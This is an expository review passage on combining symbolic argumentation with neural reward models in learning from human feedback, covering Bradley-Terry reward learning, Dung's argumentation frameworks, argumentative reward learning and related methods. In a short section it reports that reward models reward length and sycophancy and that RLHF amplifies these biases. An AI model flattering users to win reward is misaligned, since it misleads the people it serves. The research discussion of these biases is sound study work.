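# Combining Symbolic Argumentation with Neural Reward Models in Learning from Human Feedback

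## How a reward is learned from human choices and how arguments are evaluated formally

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, under a reward rule written by its designers. In RLHF, people instead compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which sample they will choose. The system then trains to score well on the reward model's predictions. The system in training is called the policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action or, in a language model, the next word. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two independent 2011 papers on learning from pairwise preferences; the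 name came later.

Formal argumentation comes from symbolic AI, an older branch of the field whose programs apply fixed rules of inference to explicit statements rather than relying on learned weights. It represents reasons as arguments, records which arguments attack which others, and computes which ones can be accepted. A reader can follow every step of this computation, unlike a reward model's. Some researchers therefore want to combine the two, using reasons that people can read and dispute to constrain the learned reward.

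Such hybrids are called "neuro-symbolic". In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and uses the term only for a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. Combining the two is attractive because each can offset the other's weaknesses. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), neural networks generalise well from partial and noisy data but often lack explicit reasoning, while symbolic systems reason soundly but fail when information is incomplete and can become too slow to run in complex environments.

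### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. The work was motivated by the difficulty of writing rewards by hand. It is unclear, for example, how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. Having a person score everything the policy does would take too long, because training can require thousands of hours of experience.

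Training runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, marks them as equal or declares them incomparable. In the third, the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its updated predictions are used to train the policy. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip.

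Developers of language models add a step before reward learning. In the standard sequence that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the model first learns to imitate answers written by experts. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and each recorded choice is a preference label. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that score highly. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer recommends a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline, and includes a draft. The rejected answer tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

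To turn labels into numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through an assumption: every item has a hidden positive strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the strength of answer A is exp(r(A)), where r(A) is its reward, then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

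P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, while a gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of three gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates one player's chance of beating the other. The formula assumes that a reward function can represent people's preferences. Zeng and colleagues explain that it can if the preferences are complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

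Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. For a single label, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

With rewards of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. The second case produces a larger correction, which lowers the first reward and raises the second. Christiano and colleagues also counted a tie as half a vote for each side. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not vanish even when one clip is far better. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of choosing the first answer from 0.73 to 0.71.

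Training then adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, commonly with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to one, a formula that Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of choice. Two answers that start out equally likely, with rewards 2 and 1, end up with probabilities of 73% and 27% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the first answer's probability is more than 99.9%. When β is small, a reward model that is slightly wrong about which answer is better can therefore make the policy choose the worse answer almost every time. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this stage, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by comparing its reward with those of the others in the group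 (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*).

### What a single score leaves out

A preference label records which answer a person preferred but not why. The preferred advice about the professor is both more polite and longer than the rejected advice, so a reward model can fit the label with the same loss by rewarding either politeness or length. More labels may separate the two, but only if people sometimes prefer a short, polite answer to a long, rude one and someone pays to collect those comparisons.

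Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) argue in *Argumentative Reward Learning* that purely neural RLHF has two problems. First, neural networks need a great deal of data, and data about human preferences is costly to collect. Second, the model does not reason explicitly about the cause of a preference, so it can learn spurious correlations and reward features that usually accompany good behaviour but have no value in themselves.

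There is plenty of evidence for the second complaint. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) among the features that reward models exploit. Studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators choose, and that RLHF dramatically amplifies even a slight skew toward length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy and found a statistically significant bias in all five, although the four newer ones did substantially better than the oldest.

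A bias toward length is hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

According to *RubricBench* (2026), ordinary reward models compress preferences into "opaque single scores". A person who disagrees with a score of 1.7 cannot tell which consideration to dispute, and a developer who suspects that the model rewarded a response for its length has to run experiments to check.

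### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation starts from the reasons. Its standard definitions come from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. Dung ignores the content of the arguments and treats each one as a point in a graph, where only the attacks matter.

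In the paper's running example, two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. I says that talks are impossible because A's government does not recognise I's government (i1). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's government either (a). I answers that A's government is a terrorist government (i2), which would justify withholding recognition. Arguments i1 and a attack each other, i2 attacks a, and nothing attacks i2.

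A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. In the quarrel, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, each argument on its own, and {i1, i2}. A conflict-free set is admissible if, for every argument that attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in turn. The set {a} is not admissible because i2 attacks a and a does not attack i2. The set {i1} is admissible because i1 attacks its only attacker, a, and {i2} is admissible because it has no attackers. The set {i1, i2} is also admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow and stay admissible, and {i1, i2} is the only one here. *Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008) describes an admissible set as a coherent point of view and a preferred extension as such a view extended as far as possible.

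Without i2, each of the other two arguments can defend itself against the other, so there are two preferred extensions, {i1} and {a}. Adding i2 back eliminates {a}. Such conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold for now but a stronger reason can overturn them. In classical logic, by contrast, a valid conclusion stays valid however many premises are added. Defeasibility suits human feedback because people correct themselves and later comparisons can show that a system has misread earlier ones.

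A well-known example of this deadlock is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was. Each argument attacks the other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself. Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension, but there may be several, or the only one may be empty, as when a framework consists of a single argument that attacks itself. A more cautious reasoner can instead compute the grounded extension, which is always unique, by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those that the current set defends. The grounded extension is {i1, i2} again in the quarrel and empty in the Nixon diamond.

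Neither outcome of the Nixon diamond would be much use for training, because two rival extensions do not settle which behaviour to reward, and an empty extension leaves no behaviour to reward.

### Preferences between arguments

Ranking the arguments can break a deadlock. Amgoud and Cayrol (2013), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (the proposal dates from 1998), let an argument withstand any attack from a lower-ranked argument. This amounts to deleting those attacks and then computing extensions as before. If the Quaker argument ranks above the Republican one, only the Quaker argument's attack remains, and in the single preferred extension Nixon is a pacifist.

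This works when attacks are mutual, but deleting a one-way attack removes the only record that the two arguments conflict. In an example from Amgoud and Cayrol's paper, A attacks B and B attacks C, but B ranks above A and C above B. Both attacks are deleted, so one extension contains all three arguments. Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* that deletion is the most common way to use preferences and has been criticized for this effect. They set out three alternatives.

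The table applies all four treatments to Dung's quarrel, on the supposition that somebody ranks a above i2.

| What happens to an attack on a higher-ranked argument | Attacks left between i2 and a | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | none | {i1, i2} and {a, i2} |
| Reverse it | a attacks i2 | {i1, i2} and {a} |
| Delete it only if the higher-ranked argument attacks back | i2 attacks a | {i1, i2} |
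| Keep it if it is one-way, and add its reverse | each attacks the other | {i1, i2} and {a} |

Under plain deletion, one of the two extensions contains both a and i2, although i2 was put forward as an objection to a. Under the third treatment, the ranking has no effect. Two systems with the same arguments and the same human ranking can therefore accept different arguments. This difference disappears if all attacks are mutual, as they are in Ward and colleagues' argumentative reward learning, where any two sufficiently different behaviours count as attacking each other.

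### Arguments with degrees of strength

The methods so far sort arguments into accepted and not accepted, but a reward is a number, and most reasons for preferring one answer to another are matters of degree. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework allows for degrees by extending Dung's graph. Arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. A gradual semantics is a formula that computes final strengths from the base scores and the graph.

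Freedman and colleagues, who train language models to argue for and against factual claims, use a gradual semantics of 2016 called DF-QuAD. The first step merges the strengths x1, …, xk of an argument's supporters into one supporting force:

S = 1 − (1 − x1) × … × (1 − xk)

With no supporters, S is 0. The same formula applied to the attackers gives an attacking force T. If b is the argument's base score, its final strength is

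b + (1 − b) × (S − T) when S is at least as large as T

b − b × (T − S) when T is larger

An argument's score therefore rises from its base score part of the way to 1 when support outweighs attack, and falls part of the way to 0 when attack outweighs support.

A claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If the two strengths were swapped, it would end at 0.4. A second supporter at 0.5 would raise the combined support S from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the claim from 0.6 to 0.65, so additional support counts for less when support is already strong. An objection can also affect the claim indirectly. If a new argument of strength 0.5 attacks the first supporter, that supporter drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the claim's attacker now outweighs it, and the claim falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Anyone who doubts the result can trace it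 back to the argument responsible.

Whether a strength of 0.6 makes the claim true depends on the threshold. Freedman and colleagues call a claim true from two thirds upwards and false from one third downwards, so this one counts as uncertain. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, use the same formula but set the threshold at 0.5, which would make the claim true. A different gradual semantics would also change the strength itself. Quadratic energy, which Han and colleagues also describe, gives this claim about 0.52. In the main versions of both systems, a neural network supplies the base scores, so the arithmetic is transparent but some of its inputs are as opaque as a reward model's score.

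### Where a symbolic layer can stand

Most attempts to combine argumentation with machine learning have been modest. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) found mostly small, basic datasets, an apparent lack of implementations, and no user studies to support the presumed benefits. In RLHF, the main design decision is where to put the symbolic layer, because its position limits what it can influence.

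Argumentation can be applied to the feedback before any reward model exists. Ward and colleagues use it to extend a small number of human preferences to many similar behaviours, and then train an ordinary reward model on the enlarged set with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy is still optimised for a reward that comes without an explanation, although the reward model is trained on more labels.

The symbolic layer can also be part of the reward calculation, so that the reward is computed from explicit parts, such as arguments or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good answer). Freedman and colleagues reward a language model according to the strength that DF-QuAD assigns to a claim after the model has argued for and against it, but they train on claims labelled true, false or uncertain, not on human preferences.

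A formal rule can also be applied outside the reward, to check the actions a policy proposes. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty in the reward only encourages compliance, because the policy may still break a rule when the gain elsewhere is large enough. A separate layer can enforce the rule by blocking the action however much reward it would bring. This guarantee holds only if the layer receives a correct description of the situation and the formal rule captures what its author meant.

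On a rival view, a poor reward model should be fixed by building a better one, and formal argumentation is unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ng and colleagues train reward models to separate spurious features from intended ones within the network. Another approach is the generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique before it gives a score. The critique gives readers reasons to examine without using formal logic, but *CARE* (2026) notes that writing one for every sampled answer is slow. *RubricBench* raises the more serious objection that such models often fabricate critiques to justify a biased judgement.

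Adding formal argumentation does not reliably improve decisions either. Han and colleagues tested an existing argument-based method on predicting outcomes in six collections of debates and discussions. It was right about 65% of the time, while a language model that answered directly was right 74% of the time. Their own method reached 78%. It applies the same DF-QuAD formula but builds its arguments around the actual speakers and starts from a model's estimate of the answer. The task was prediction rather than reward learning, but both argument-based methods used the same formula, so the difference between them must have come from the arguments and scores that the neural models fed into it.

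## Reasoning over human feedback before the reward model is trained

Formal reasoning can enter RLHF as early as the preference labels. Its supporters point out that a label is rarely about just one pair of behaviours. Someone who prefers a robot's route along the wall to one through the middle of the room might do so because people work in the middle, and the same reason applies to dozens of similar routes that nobody has asked about. In ordinary reward learning, the network has to learn this from further labels. Supporters would instead have a program work out what the existing labels imply, then train the network on the conclusions. According to Ward and colleagues, this reduces the burden on the user and makes the reward model more robust.

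*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. Among other things, it suggests generating training data with a formal system of normative reasoning (reasoning about what one ought to do or prefer), such as Dung's argumentation frameworks. People supply initial judgments, and an algorithm derives sets of mutually consistent arguments from them. A language model then trains on the derived judgments and arguments, in the hope that it gets better at reaching sound conclusions and at noticing when two judgments are incompatible.

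Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a model can learn to reason reliably by imitating human judgments, although training on them directly would be simpler. They add that without a formal theory, the only general way to check a system's normative reasoning is to compare it with human judgments, which are often wrong. They concede that the theory must ultimately be checked against human judgments too.

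They compare their suggestion to deductive closure training, in which a language model trains on statements that follow logically from other statements. But conclusions reached by argumentation, unlike those of classical logic, are defeasible. If a later judgment defeats an argument, every label derived from that argument should be removed, yet a network already trained on those labels will still be influenced by them until someone retrains it.

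Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when the initial judgments conflict, several defensible sets of arguments may exist, and that keeping all of them may be crucial to avoid dogmatism. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot do this. If one set yields the label "A over B" and another yields "B over A", the loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards, which is also what the model would learn from a person who is indifferent between them.

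Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this as a research direction and report no experiments. Ward and colleagues had tried a much simpler version two years earlier.

### Argumentative reward learning in six steps

In argumentative reward learning, the arguments are trajectories. A trajectory is a record of the states a system passed through and the actions it took over one stretch of behaviour. The procedure has six steps:

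1. The policy produces a set of trajectories.
2. A program compares every pair of trajectories. If the two are more than 0.2 apart at any time step, it records that each attacks the other.
3. A person looks at some of the pairs and says which trajectory is better.
4. The program computes the preferred extensions and lifts the labels to them. If the person preferred a member of one extension to a member of another, every member of the first now counts as preferred to every member of the second.
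5. A reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
6. The policy trains to score well on the reward model.

Suppose there are four trajectories around an obstacle. A and B go left and stay close to each other, while C and D go right and do the same. Every left-hand route and every right-hand route attack each other. The set {A, B} is a preferred extension because it has no internal conflict, counters every attack from C or D, and cannot include either of them without creating a conflict. For the same reasons, {C, D} is also a preferred extension.

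Now the person says that A is better than C. The program ranks {A, B} above {C, D} and records four labels: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. It adds no labels comparing A with B or C with D. In general, one label between a group of m trajectories and a group of n becomes m × n labels, so a single comparison between two groups of ten would yield 100.

The reward model sees four labels where there was one, and cannot tell which of the four came from a person.

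### The maze experiment

Ward and colleagues tested the method on 100 trajectories in a maze. Their program found 8,230 attacks. Since it records each conflict in both directions, 4,115 of the 4,950 possible pairs of trajectories conflicted. The other 835 pairs, about 17%, counted as similar.

These numbers give a rough idea of how far a label could spread. The average trajectory was similar to about 17 others. If the trajectories had formed clean groups of equal size, there would have been five or six groups of about 18, and one label between two groups would have become about 300 labels.

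With 100 human labels, symbolic argumentation raised the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons from 0.798 to 0.847, removing about a quarter of the errors. Using 200 labels without argumentation raised accuracy to 0.896, about twice the gain. Adding argumentation to the 200 labels did not improve accuracy further (0.893).

This is roughly what one would expect of a method that fills in missing labels, since there are fewer gaps to fill as more labels are collected. The pattern also suggests that the maze did not divide into groups as cleanly as assumed in the calculation above. Six clean groups form only 15 pairs, so 100 well-spread labels would have settled all of them and a second hundred would have added very little. But accuracy with argumentation rose from 0.847 to 0.893.

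The policy results are harder to interpret. With 200 labels, the policy trained on the argumentative reward model did better than the one trained on the reward model learned from human labels alone, although the two reward models were equally accurate. This can happen because test accuracy weights every comparison equally, while a policy is affected only by errors about the behaviour it is trained towards. The difference could also be chance. Ward and colleagues trained three policies on each reward model, and reinforcement learning results often differ considerably between runs. Even if the two reward models were equally good, all three policies from one of them would beat all three from the other in one experiment out of ten. Each set of three runs also shares one reward model, so the runs measure variation from policy training but not from which pairs the person happened to label.

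Ward and colleagues also tried an iterated version, which repeats the cycle, and the method did worse. One possible explanation is that trajectories become more alike as the policy improves. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would then group good routes with slightly better ones, just when the policy still has to learn the difference between them. The experiment does not show whether this happened.

The maze task shows that the procedure is feasible and can help when there are few labels, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is on average or whether the procedure helps at all in a task where position matters less.

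### Closeness in place of reasons

The argument for lifting labels was that the reason behind a label also applies to similar cases. But the maze program contains no reasons, only a distance and a threshold. Two routes can stay within 0.2 of each other throughout even though one scrapes a wall, and the person may have preferred the other because it doesn't. Routes that are far apart can also share the one feature the person cares about, such as arriving quickly. Closeness is a fair substitute for a reason when the value of a route depends mainly on where it goes, which makes a maze with a goal a favourable case.

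Argumentation theory also adds little here. Defence mattered in Dung's example of the two governments, where i2 protected i1 against a. But when all attacks are mutual, every argument defends itself, so any set without internal conflict is admissible. A preferred extension is then a maximal clique, meaning a group of mutually similar trajectories to which no other can be added. Finding these groups is a form of clustering, and an ordinary clustering algorithm without arguments might do just as well.

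Similarity is not transitive, which causes a problem for the lifting step. Suppose A is close to B and B is close to C, but A and C are more than 0.2 apart. The preferred extensions are then {A, B} and {B, C}. If the person prefers A to C, B is in both the better group and the worse one, and the label alone does not determine where B belongs.

The number of groups can also be very large. Suppose 40 trajectories form 20 pairs and all follow the same route, except that each pair has its own time step at which one member swerves 0.15 to the left and the other 0.15 to the right. The two members are 0.3 apart at that step, so they attack each other. Trajectories from different pairs are never more than 0.15 apart, so they do not attack each other. Each preferred extension contains one member of every pair, which makes 2^20 extensions, or just over a million, and every further pair doubles the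 number. A large application would probably have to sample the extensions or replace them with something that takes less computation.

Finally, lifting labels spreads mistakes. In the four-trajectory example, one mistake by the person produces four wrong labels, and with groups as large as those in the maze, it could produce about 300. If a tenth of the person's labels are wrong, then on average about a tenth of the lifted labels will be wrong too, but the errors will come in blocks. Correct labels on similar trajectories limit the damage from an isolated error, but when a whole group's labels are reversed, there are no correct labels nearby to offset them. A program could reduce this risk by taking the majority of several labels between the same two groups before lifting. With three independent labels and a 10% error rate, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

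### Asking people for their reasons

Several of these problems would be smaller if people stated their reasons instead of leaving a program to infer them from distances. This has been done outside reward learning. Rago and colleagues describe a 2007 method in which experts attach arguments to individual training examples. An expert can say that an example belongs to a class because of certain features or despite others, and the program must learn rules consistent with these arguments. The method's developers tested it on three standard datasets.

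The same format would suit preference labels. In the example of the late assignment, the label "this reply, because it is polite and despite its length" would show which of the two features mattered, and a program could then extend the preference to other polite replies without favoring length. Each label would take the person more time, and the program would need a way to tell whether a new reply is polite, which is the problem of translating text into symbols.

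Reinforcement learning researchers have also used arguments written by experts. Toni, who co-wrote the work on argumentative reward learning, had earlier worked with Gao on argumentation-accelerated reinforcement learning, in which an expert writes arguments that each recommend an action under some condition and ranks them by the values they promote. *ORLA*, by Otero, Craandijk and Bex, illustrates such arguments with traffic rules: stop if the light is red, but continue if a traffic officer directs you to. When an officer waves a car through a red light, both arguments apply, and the car continues because the second ranks higher.

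In each situation, a program discards the arguments whose conditions do not hold, deletes attacks from lower-ranked arguments on higher-ranked ones, and computes which arguments are acceptable. The learner earns some extra reward for taking the actions that the acceptable arguments recommend. Gao and colleagues applied this method to simulated robot soccer in 2012, using tactics supplied by people who know the game. Rago and colleagues report that it significantly improved the learned policies. Gao and Toni later extended the method to several learners at once.

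These arguments have content, which the maze program lacked. They also save a different resource, trial and error, because the learner starts with good advice. The learner has an ordinary reward, and nobody labels any preferences. Otero and colleagues point out that the finished agent is no easier to explain than one trained without arguments, since the arguments only guided its exploration. Their own system keeps the arguments as the policy and learns to rank them, but from a score in a soccer-like game, not from human judgments. Rago and colleagues object more generally that the benefits of using argumentation to improve learning usually depend on an expert being available, and that it is unclear whether modern machine learning has already moved past the problems these methods solve.

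### Merging conflicting labels with soft logic

Reasoning can also decide which label to believe. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robots, uses logic for this purpose. It belongs to a neighbouring line of work because it uses no argumentation frameworks and its training labels are synthetic rather than human. A language model produces one label by reading each trajectory as a series of numbers, such as positions and gripper states. A vision-language model produces the other from selected frames of the same trajectory.

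The vision model and the language model make different mistakes. In one comparison, neither trajectory opened the door. The vision model could not choose between the final images, while the language model detected from the coordinates that the first gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. In another, one gripper grasped the door on the hinge side. The vision model detected this, but the language model rated the two trajectories as equal.

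Each model judges the same pair several times, with the order of the trajectories shuffled, and its majority answer becomes its label. The model's confidence in that label is the average of the share of answers that match the label and the mean confidence stated in those answers. If four out of five answers favour the first trajectory with a mean confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Four rules then combine the models' labels.

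| The two labels | Further condition | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | At least one model is confident | The shared label |
| Disagree | The vision model is confident and the trajectories look different | The vision model's label |
| Disagree | The language model is confident and one trajectory is much jerkier than the other | The language model's label |
| Either | Neither model is confident | Undecided |

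"Confident" and "different" are matters of degree, so the rules cannot simply be true or false. Wang and colleagues therefore use probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1 and every rule has a weight. When a rule has several conditions, the program computes their combined truth value by adding up the individual values and subtracting one less than the number of conditions. If the result is negative, it counts as 0. A rule is satisfied when its conclusion is at least as true as its combined conditions. Any shortfall is a penalty, called a hinge loss because it is zero up to a certain point and grows from there.

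Suppose the vision model labels trajectory A as better with a confidence of 0.9, and the visual difference scores 0.8. The language model labels B as better with a confidence of 0.7, and the difference in jerkiness scores 0.6. The vision rule has four conditions: the labels disagree (1), the vision model chose A (1), its confidence is high (0.9) and the trajectories look different (0.8). Their combined truth value is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 3 = 0.7, so the label A should have a value of at least 0.7. The same calculation for the language rule gives B at least 0.3. The values of A, B and "undecided" must add up to 1, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0 satisfy every rule without penalty.

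The rules often require values that sum to more than 1. If they require 0.85 for A and 0.5 for B, the total is 1.35, so at least one rule can't be fully satisfied. The program picks the values that minimize the weighted sum of penalties. With equal weights and squared penalties, the excess of 0.35 is split equally between the two rules, which leaves A with 0.675 and B with 0.325. A larger weight on the vision rule would give A a higher value.

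This search is fast because the problem is convex, meaning that any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) shows that the same calculation can be derived both as a relaxation of the much harder problem of choosing true or false for every statement and as exact inference in Łukasiewicz logic, an older logic for statements that are true to a degree.

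Explicit formulas let readers check for errors, and one formula in *PRIMT* appears to contain one. An appendix works through the vision rule with three of its four conditions but subtracts 3, when it should subtract 2 for three conditions. As printed, the penalty could never rise above zero, so the rule would have no effect. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since the rules did make a difference in the experiments.

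Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, two in locomotion and six in manipulation. On two tasks, they also removed the soft logic and used whichever label had the higher confidence. They describe the resulting drop in performance as especially severe, but they show it only as learning curves, so its exact size is hard to quote. A variant that gave the text and images together to a single model, with no rules, also did poorly.

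Wang and colleagues state figures only for two parts of the method that involve no logic. In one, a language model makes a small change to a preferred trajectory so that it becomes worse, for example by adding a hesitation before grasping. In the other, an extra loss term directs the reward model's attention to the changed step. They measured how well the learned reward tracked the true one with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a reward that does no better than a constant. In an object-picking task, the full method reached 0.84. It reached 0.34 without the altered trajectories, and 0.01 with them but without the extra loss term. It is therefore uncertain how much of the method's success is due to its logic.

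Wang and colleagues checked the idea behind their conflict rules against expert human labels for 200 pairs of trajectories in a button-pressing task. The vision model was generally more accurate when the trajectories looked more different, and the language model was generally more accurate when they differed more in jerkiness. These results support the conflict rules for that task. The rule for agreement has weaker support. In the failures that Wang and colleagues analyse, both the text-based and the image-based judgments came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two judgments from the same model may share a mistake.

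### Does symbolic structure save labels?

*PRIMT* needs no human labels for training because GPT-4o replaces the human labelers. Running the models cost about $80 to $124 per task on average, compared with an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 for 20,000 human labels. A method that used the same synthetic labels without the logic would also need no human labels, although it would probably learn a worse reward.

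*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) reports that its PRIOR framework halves the feedback required. PRIOR addresses the credit assignment problem, which arises because a label marks one whole trajectory as better than another without identifying the steps that made it better. It adds terms to the reward model's loss that shift reward towards the steps that seem to matter. Two auxiliary networks estimate each step's importance. One predicts the end of a trajectory from the earlier steps, and the other predicts which of two trajectories the teacher will prefer. Both networks take symbolic descriptions of the steps as input. The symbols influence the reward model's training as soft constraints, without formal inference.

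The claim rests on a small experiment in which an agent had to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. PRIOR learned a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE, an established method for learning from preferences, needed 96. The teacher was a program that always preferred the trajectory with the lower average distance to the goal.

There were eight symbols, one for each edge and each corner. None of them is true in the 36 inner cells, so those cells all have the same description. One symbol is true only in the bottom right corner, which is the goal, so the person who chose the symbols had in effect already marked the most important cell.

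When PEBBLE failed with 40 comparisons, it had learned that cells further from the goal deserve less reward, but it had made all rewards positive. An agent that earns reward at every step has an incentive to keep wandering. Labels give little information about whether rewards should be positive or negative, because a Bradley-Terry prediction depends only on the difference between two rewards. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be zero or below, PEBBLE found the best policy with 40 comparisons as well. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.54 against 0.82 for PEBBLE's.

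They also ran PRIOR without symbols, on the agent's raw observations. The agent still learned to reach the goal, though the reward was a poorer match. So in this experiment the symbols improved the shape of the reward, but most of the reduction in the labels needed seems to have come from the loss terms.

The next version of the method supports this reading. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) drops the symbols and instead trains a neural network to predict what happens next in the environment. The steps that get the most attention in the network's predictions count as important. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this method reached a success rate of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. These labels were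 also synthetic, but the tasks were far harder than the grid, and the reduction in feedback was about as large as the one first reported with symbols.

SURF is a neural counterpart to the lifting step in argumentative reward learning. It lets the reward model label further pairs itself and then trains the model on those labels. In Verma and Metcalf's comparison, SURF scored 0.55 on locomotion tasks and PEBBLE scored 0.48, while both scored 0.56 on robot-arm tasks. Such extra labels evidently help in some settings and not in others, as they did in the maze. Showing that argumentation in particular saves labels would require comparing it with SURF and with plain clustering, on the same trajectories and with the same labels from real people.

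### After 2022

Argumentative reward learning appears to have no published replication or extension. Ward and colleagues presented it as a poster at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Two years later, Rago and colleagues surveyed the field, and their table of methods that use argumentation to improve learning had two entries for reinforcement learning, neither of which was argumentative reward learning.

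The closest later work, *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), keeps human preferences but uses arguments differently. A judge model learns from a dataset of preferences between pairs of actions. On its own, it picked the preferred action 65% of the time. Other models then learned to present evidence for an action, and with six pieces of evidence the judge picked the preferred action almost 90% of the time. But all the evidence in this test supported the preferred action, so part of the gain may show only that the judge can be persuaded. A second test addresses this by training an adversary to argue for the other action.

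Freedman and colleagues, whose reward comes from an argument graph, moved further from the original idea in 2026 and do without human preferences altogether.

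## Computing the reward from arguments

When arguments are used only to reason over labels, a neural network still computes the reward, so a person who thinks a score is wrong has nothing specific to dispute. Some researchers propose computing the score from the arguments instead. A program gathers arguments for and against a behaviour, works out which to accept or how strong they are, and turns the result into a reward. Anyone who disagrees with the reward can point to the argument at fault, and correcting that argument changes the reward. Researchers call this property contestability.

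Designers can write the arguments once by hand and reuse them throughout training, or a language model can write new ones for each case.

### Judges with hand-written arguments

*AJAR* (2023) applies the manual approach to a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network in which every household, office or school has a learning agent that decides how much energy to use, store, give away or buy. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, describes the four judges that set the agents' rewards. Each judge represents one moral value: security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness (similar comfort for everyone) or environmental sustainability (little trade with the national grid).

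A judge is a Dung-style argument graph in which each argument has a condition that determines whether it currently applies. The designers also label each argument as supporting the agent's behaviour, opposing it or neither. After each action, the judge removes the arguments whose conditions are false, computes the grounded extension of the rest, and counts the accepted arguments that support the behaviour and those that oppose it.

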